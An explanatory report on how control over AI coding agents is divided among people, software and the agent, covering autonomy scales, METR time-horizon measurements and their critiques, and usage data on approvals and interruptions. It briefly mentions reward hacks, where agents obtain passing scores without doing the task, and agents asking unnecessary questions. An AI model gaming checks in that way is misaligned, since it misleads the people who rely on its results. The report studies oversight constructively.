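# Where control sits in long-running AI agent deployments

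## What does it mean to control an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. While a chatbot replies with text that the user has to act on, an agent can run code, edit files, call online services and send messages itself, and it may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Programmers adopted agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million agent actions and found that almost half were in software engineering.

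Controlling an agent means deciding what its work is for, how the work proceeds, when it starts, or whether the outcome is acceptable. People can make those decisions themselves or leave them to ordinary software or to the agent.

### How an agent works

The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the person's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the person or a tool call, a request for one action such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt, and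 queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

A turn runs from the person's message to that closing message and can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is a series of turns on one piece of work. The harness resends the history each time it calls the model, so the prompt keeps growing. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness eventually replaces the history with a summary, and the person can lose some control when it does. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions given only in conversation may be lost in the summary, whereas those in the project's main instruction file are kept.

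Larger jobs also use an orchestrator, a program or agent that divides work among other agents and collects the results. For example, a Claude Code session can hand a task to a subagent that has its own tools and permissions and returns only a summary. The person in charge may then be reading one agent's account of what other agents reported.

### The parts of control, and who can hold them

Goal-setting is deciding what the agent should achieve and what counts as done. Instruction is telling the agent, before or during the work, how to pursue the goal. Linkage is connecting one piece of work to the next by starting runs, passing on results, supplying access, and putting the output to use.

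People keep these kinds of control in very different proportions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These categories match goal-setting and instruction only loosely, because Anthropic counted the choice of overall approach as planning. The study also left out runs with no person present, where linkage matters most. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a similar division more generally, in which people for now mostly specify the end goal and the system forms the sub-goals and plans, much as a passenger names a destination and a driverless taxi works out the manoeuvres.

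Linkage needs its own category because a person can provide a lot of it without directing the work. Someone who spends an afternoon copying one agent's output into another agent's prompt hasn't set a goal or suggested a method, but the work stops if she stops copying.

Goal-setting, instruction and linkage leave out much of what people do while an agent runs. An engineer who approves a proposed command, for example, is checking the agent's work, not choosing its goal or explaining how to reach it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, though it concedes that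 experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more input. On either interpretation, checking is a part of control in its own right, and it includes approving, interrupting and reviewing what the agent does. People also check some things more carefully than others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

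Several parties can hold each part of control. The model's developer exercises control through training, before any job begins. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so every deployment includes a little checking. The deployer (the person or organisation that sets the agent up) chooses its tools and limits, and in Claude Code can impose settings that individual users cannot override. The user makes the requests. Codex ranks messages by source, with system messages first, then those of the "developer" (here meaning whoever configures the application), then the user's.

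Ordinary software can also hold control. A scheduler starts runs, a test suite accepts or rejects code, and a hook (a small program attached to a fixed point in the agent's loop) runs regardless of what the model produces. The agent decides whatever people and other software have not settled, which can include whether the work is finished. Anthropic points out that if an agent has no check it can run, it alone decides when it is done.

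### An invented example: repairing tests at night

Suppose a small company has an agent that spends each night repairing failing software tests, which are short programs that check that the company's product still works. The senior engineer who set up the agent is its deployer, and a colleague on duty is its user. At first, the agent asks for approval before running any command that changes a file or reaches the network. Then the engineer changes one setting, and a classifier (a second model trained to spot dangerous actions) reviews those commands instead.

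| Step | Part of control | Supplied by, when the agent asks first | Supplied by, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the project | Goal-setting | Deployer | Deployer |
| Define "fixed": all tests pass, none deleted | Goal-setting | Deployer | Deployer |
| Start the run at 2 a.m. | Linkage | Scheduler | Scheduler |
| Find the cause and choose a repair | Instruction | Agent | Agent |
| Approve risky commands | Checking | User | **Classifier** |
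| Set the run going again after each pause | Linkage | User | **Harness** |
| Review the finished fix | Checking | User | User |
| Release it | Linkage | User | User |

Two entries change because, by clicking, the user had both checked the command and restarted the work. Under the old setting, the run would have stopped at its first risky command until someone woke up and clicked. The new setting did not give the agent any new ability or change its goal.

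Claude Code has this switch. According to Anthropic, the harness stops and asks the person before most such actions in Manual mode, while a classifier reviews them in auto mode. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode. Auto mode shifts control of the check from the user to the company that trained the classifier and to any deployer who adds rules of its own. In Anthropic's own trials, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the person.

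If the senior engineer had instead allowed automatic release whenever the tests pass, ordinary software would have handled the last two rows, and the user would have had nothing left to do on a night when no commands were blocked.

Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes a real product close to this example, in which an agent takes the top bug from a list at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and opens a draft for people to review. In its instructions for these scheduled tasks, Anthropic tells whoever writes the saved prompt to spell out what success looks like, because the agent will have nobody to ask during the run. The saved prompt cannot count as consent to anything the agent does later in the run. A status of "succeeded" in the history means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so somebody has to open the record to find out whether the agent fixed the bug.

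### Scales of autonomy

Researchers and engineers have tried to reduce all this to levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of such schemes, sorts them by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model and tools fixed and varying only what is left for the user to do. An operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes over some of the tasks. A consultant can comment and ask for changes but cannot take direct control. An approver supplies passwords and signs off on consequential steps. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency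 off-switch. Because the same agent can operate at any of the five levels, they conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

Before the change of setting, the nightly agent is hard to place among these levels. It works out every repair itself, which suggests the approver level. But it takes no risky action without permission, and Feng and colleagues give an agent that must consult its user before each action as their example of low autonomy. The agent directs its own work while a person still checks it, and a single level can't describe both. The levels also leave out the scheduler that starts the run.

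*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, without running the agent. Two of the five attributes scored concern impact: which actions the code permits, and how far the surrounding environment confines them. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions among agents have a fixed course or an end, whether the code calls for human input, and how well people can observe the system. Three raters scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which one parameter sets human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". Eight of the ten allowed the agent to run arbitrary code, and seven got the top autonomy score for never requesting user input.

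The attributes are better kept separate than averaged. The application GPT-Academic, for example, scored at the autonomous extreme for actions, environment and orchestration, but at the opposite extreme for human input because it always consults the user. An average would make it look moderately autonomous. The scores are also less reliable than they look in a table. The raters agreed fairly well overall (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on actions (0.30). Nor can raters tell from the code whether an agent that asks after every mouse click is under closer control than one that asks only after several searches have failed.

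The best-known scale among working programmers is a ladder by the engineer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building one's own orchestrator. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects that a single rung combines the question of how far one agent may go by itself with the separate question of how many agents are running and who coordinates them. He calls the failure this hides "fleet cosplay", in which a person runs dozens of agents in parallel but carries every result from one to the next by hand. That person ranks near the top of the ladder despite having handed over almost none of the work of coordinating the agents.

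Osmani then ranks his own six levels on a single scale, with coordination of many agents at the top, which brings back some of the problem he had diagnosed. His checklist for each run works better because it lists the goal, scope, non-goals, permissions, stopping condition, evidence, escalation and budget as separate entries, so a team could specify half of them tightly and leave the rest open.

### Able, permitted, and actually doing

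Disputes about autonomy often confuse what an agent can do alone with what it is allowed to do alone and what it actually does alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates ability and permission on separate five-level scales and applies them to systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. One system finds gaps in drilling data, traces the cause and starts a job to refill them. It can pursue such a goal unaided, but the company lets it act only under supervision because a bad refill can corrupt data that other systems use. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out defined tasks but is only allowed to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. In both cases the company deliberately set permission one level below ability, though two cases chosen by the framework's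 designers do not prove that it works elsewhere.

An agent can become more capable without gaining more permission. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates faults with read-only access. Letting it choose its own diagnostic queries makes it more capable, but it still cannot change anything. Permission also has to exist outside the prompt. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes instructions, which influence what an agent proposes, from controls, which determine which actions go through. In Codex, the sandbox enforces limits on file and network access for the built-in command tool, but not for tools from other suppliers, which Bolin notes must enforce their own limits.

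Only records of use show what agents actually do. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns grew steadily longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. It inferred a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people were giving them. Anthropic notes that turn length is a rough measure of independence, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. Agents can also do less on their own than they are allowed to. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

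Published tests can blur these distinctions as well. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision, but their proposed evaluation starts with the agent working alone and adds help from a user until the agent passes. This finds the least help the agent needs, which is a measure of ability. The time horizon, the length of task an agent can be expected to complete, also measures ability. A deployer could give the same agent far more or far less supervision than it needs.

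*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets all three aside and defines an agent as autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. A self-driving car whose owner can override the trip is therefore merely delegated. By this definition, the nightly repair agent is never autonomous, under either setting. But the definition also implies that an engineer who reads every fix has the same control as one who has not opened the log for a month.

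## How long a task can agents complete alone in tests?

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known measurements of what agents can do without help. For each model, it estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task it expects an agent to complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In its November 2026 update, METR estimated a time horizon of about one human working week for leading models. The estimate covers only tasks for which someone else has already written down the goal and the test of success.

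### Timing people, then running agents

METR describes its method on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on each task. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can.

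The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of one, two and eight hours give a length of about two and a half hours, while their ordinary average is over three and a half. METR typically collects about four attempts per task. But it had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, and relied on an expert's figure for those instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

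METR then connects the model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Every run has limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A scoring program marks each run as a success or failure.

The last step is to fit a curve. Agents usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the results for each model. It plots success against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight hours to sixteen. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, the curve is

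$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The horizon for any other success rate follows from it:

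$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times the 16-hour task length has to be halved. On the same curve, the agent would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks and 31% of 40-hour tasks.

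METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, writes the 80% horizon as $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. The two versions agree, but METR's $\beta$ is on a different scale, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87. Using one version's slope in the other's formula gives the wrong horizon.

### What a 50% success rate means

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's runs, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with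 the 60% or so expected if runs were independent, given a task's length and the model's ability.

An agent that can do a particular two-hour job may do it reliably every night, but if it can't do the job, trying again will help little. A deployer can't tell from the agent's time horizon alone which of these cases applies to her job.

Most deployers would also want a success rate higher than 50% or 80% before leaving an agent alone with something important. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. The agent in the example above has a 99% horizon of about five minutes on the logistic curve. If success instead started at 100% and fell by a fixed proportion with each extra hour of human work, an agent with the same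 16-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared these two kinds of curve on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves put the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. The paper uses the logistic curve as a convenient description of the data and does not claim that it describes how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems. The 50% point is therefore fairly reliable, but estimates at the far ends of the curve rest mostly on assumption.

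### The November 2026 update

Horizons have grown from minutes to hours in a few years. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models accurately. When it added Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

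METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

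The new suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, not measurements. Having four experts attempt a single forty-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and some of them would fail. The figure of "a working week" therefore rests largely on somebody's judgement of how long the work would take a person.

METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) tested it and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results a program can check. METR based this judgement mainly on one test, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

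### How well the numbers hold up

METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in those times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

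METR's horizon estimates also depend on its practice of averaging only people's successful attempts. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes in two hours, METR records it as a two-hour task, though it was plainly harder than that. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short and true growth faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

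Nguyen and Fithian question the more basic assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve estimated from all 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and thirty minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one than from thirty minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

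Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures tested. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part.

They also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into hours. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well, even if its values in hours are slightly off.

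Neither critique undermines the exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly leave it unchallenged, and point out that the curves are fitted without release dates, so the method could not have built in the trend. Model rankings are also more reliable than the hour estimates, at least when the gap between two models is large. Nguyen and Fithian do warn that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the old suite, whose longest tasks took people about 30 hours. A step from 40 hours to 80 could therefore be a much bigger or much smaller advance than a step from four to eight. METR's headline figure moved into that range in November 2026, a month after they wrote.

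### What METR decides before the agent starts

According to METR, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent spends on it. People often misread a 16-hour horizon as meaning that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one go and look fewer things up. A task that takes an expert two days might take an agent an afternoon. Measuring how long agents run in practice requires usage logs.

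A long deployment also does not require a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The tasks it counts as long are harder to divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. An agent that repairs failing software tests every night for a year might never face a task longer than an hour or two.

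Agents work alone in these tests only in the sense that they choose the steps, which can involve a great deal of work. Each METR task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer, and a program that scores it, so METR has set the problem and decided what counts as solving it before the run begins.

METR's staff and software set up access to the model, choose the harness, start the runs and restart them when the equipment breaks, which it often does. With no failures, the thousand or so runs in an evaluation would take about a day, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks.

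People also check the results, even for models that METR considers able to do many hours of expert work. After the scoring program has graded a run, METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without really doing the task. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

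So the time horizon measures how well an agent carries out a task when someone else has set the goal. That suits a job like the nightly repairs, where the engineer has already defined success, but it has little bearing on whether the agent could decide which parts of the product deserved the company's attention.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update begins to test some of what the horizon leaves out. In one new task, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. The model had to decide what was worth measuring and how to tell whether the measurement had worked. METR makes those decisions for the agent in its ordinary tasks.

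Press accounts of the outcome differ. According to the summary line of Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the same labels but adds that METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The borderline rating and the employees' view can both be right if a design can meet the scoring standard without being one that METR would want to run.

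In another task, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. No program can determine how good an argument is, so to do well on this task a model has to judge arguments as capable human readers do.

Training methods may explain why models lag on such work. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. As Newsroom America explains, this method works well where software can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's ordinary tasks also need an automatic check, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train on. The time horizon therefore probably rises faster than general ability.

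It is hard to say how much faster. There are few judgement tasks, and a label such as "borderline" doesn't convert into hours, so nobody can yet draw a trend line for judgement to compare with the one for execution. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is generally sceptical of rapid-takeover forecasts, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

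### Tests compared with real work

The most common complaint about METR's tasks is that they are tidier than real jobs, and METR agrees. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, success rates fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Horizons also vary by field, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure may not work at all in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on video understanding, how long a task took people was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed.

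OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) estimated the gap by comparing internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's chart. At OpenAI, the workplace horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, while the expected horizon was roughly nine hours, or 33 times longer. At Google, the workplace horizon was nine minutes and the expected one was roughly six hours, or 41 times longer.

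If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length in both settings, a 33-fold gap means that an agent that succeeds on 80% of METR-style tasks of a given length would succeed on about 16% of workplace tasks of the same length.

Naam's comparison is indirect because METR had not measured these models on its own tasks. He estimated their time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, so any error in that conversion also affects the ratio. His larger figures, gaps of 133 times for OpenAI and 177 times for Google, compare each company's workplace result with his estimate for the best model available on 1 September. They therefore reflect a difference between models as well as the difference between tests and work. Some workplace tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

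Part of the gap could come from how METR measures human time. Its times are for people new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor, and METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would need in their normal job. If a task takes a newcomer two hours and an insider 20 minutes, an agent that completes it has done a two-hour task by METR's measure but a 20-minute task by the company's. The two measures would then differ by a factor of six for the same work by the agent. This would still be a real limitation for an employer who already has the insider, because the agent would save only 20 minutes of that person's time.

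These discounts are unlikely to explain all of a factor of 30 or 40, and Naam's evidence on growth is a bigger problem for extending METR's trend to ordinary jobs. OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, though that is only four months of data from one company. The 3.6-month doubling stands up well to the statistical criticisms, but nobody has shown that it applies beyond well-specified tasks.

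Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, also tested six models on tasks that its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index.

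## How often do people step in while an agent works?

METR tests agents with nobody there to help them, but in ordinary use people can interrupt an agent, answer its questions or correct it after it stops. In usage logs from two collections of coding sessions, people interrupted about 4% to 9% of turns. They corrected the agent far more often after it had stopped, doing so in nearly half of their prompts in the one collection with data on this.

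The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which used two sources. The first was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see how long the agent ran, what stopped it and what the user did next. But Claude Code is a single product, used overwhelmingly for programming. The second was Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not reliably link one request to the next, so it examined tool calls one at a time. It could read the conversation leading up to each action but could not see whether anyone reviewed the result later.

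### Most turns last less than a minute

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as steady.

Only the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who sends Claude Code a hundred messages a day would get a turn this long about once every ten days. The 99.9th percentile fell slightly from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to narrower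 work tasks.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University later gathered an independent set of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

A third dataset comes from Jellyfish, which sells engineering metrics to software companies. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median Claude Code turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The formula adds a minute to every turn, so a one-minute median shows only that a typical turn is very short. The measured time also includes time the agent spends waiting. Jellyfish examined a few of the longest runs and found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for automated builds and tests, and another that woke every ten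 minutes to check something and produced nothing.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds | One minute (the minimum) |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes | 94 minutes, including waits |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 4.5% | Cannot separate these from added context |

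Jellyfish also reports that turns in the longest group produce about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) per turn as those in the shortest group. But the longest turns run for more than an hour and a half, while typical ones run for about a minute, so the long turns probably produce fewer commits per hour.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with 750 sessions turned these requests off about twice as often as newcomers. Experienced users also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often.

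The same people can both trust an agent more and stop it more often, because approving actions and interrupting are two ways of supervising it. If the agent is about to edit the wrong file, a user who gets a permission request can refuse it, but a user who has turned requests off has to notice the mistake and stop the agent while it is running. As more people turn requests off, interruptions should rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

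Anthropic describes the change as a shift in how people supervise, but it may have other causes. A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per turn can rise without anyone becoming more watchful. The experienced users may also have been very heavy users from the start, which could explain some of the difference between them and new users. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it published in February had averaged about five a day.

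Later figures from Anthropic suggest that the share of sessions in full auto-approve understates how much people had stopped approving actions. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, but 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. Almost half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows nearly anything. A user with a rule like that still has permission requests switched on but sees few of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes some of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

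On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, except where the user had already chosen another mode. A session without approvals therefore no longer shows that the user decided to trust the agent. Auto mode's classifier now also intervenes in some sessions. At Gusto, an early adopter of auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

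### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons it found. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
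| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People often interrupted for reasons other than to correct the agent. In 14% of interruptions, the person had got what they needed, or wanted to do the next step by hand. Another 17% were mostly because the agent was slow or did too much. Only 5% changed the agent's goal. The table gives reasons for 92% of the agent's own stops but only 68% of interruptions.

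Some of the agent's stops also had little to do with its ability. When it stops to ask for a password, the deployer could have avoided the pause by granting access beforehand. (Whether that would be wise is another matter.)

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers published in November, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Respondents could pick several reasons, so these percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's. People may also remember correcting an agent better than they remember getting impatient with it.

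People seem especially likely to interrupt an agent when it presents a finished plan, just before it starts acting, when changing direction is easiest. In the Stanford data, the tool call that presents a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. This fits with Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than individual actions.

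The two studies differ on whether agents ask for help more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In Baumann and colleagues' examples of clarification, the agent uses a special tool for asking the user questions, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply may not have counted. Anthropic's list of stops is broader and includes requests for test results and passwords. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so a high rate of asking is not good in itself.

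### Corrections after the agent stops

When a turn lasts 20 seconds, most people will wait until it ends to complain. The Stanford researchers counted a user's next message as "pushback" if it corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions brought the total to 50.2%.

People corrected the agent about as often in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the code they kept as in sessions where they wrote more of the code themselves.

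The 46% is approximate because a small language model labelled the messages, and in a test against 100 human labels, it agreed on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. The sample is also unusual. It includes only developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire and used it on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code. If a user throws away everything the agent did, the log never reaches the public project. Some of the worst sessions are therefore probably missing, which would make the true rates higher.

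Pushback and interruptions both stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, although the models improved a great deal. This may be because people gave better agents bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual users of OpenAI's Codex made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. A language model estimated these times from the text of the requests, in a 0.1% sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

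If the open-source developers also moved on to bigger jobs, each correction in September covered more work than one in January. A person could then correct the agent just as often while contributing a smaller share of the finished product. In the Codex data, people also tended to ask for the biggest piece of work first. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, and later messages mostly asked for narrower changes.

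### Agents that other companies build

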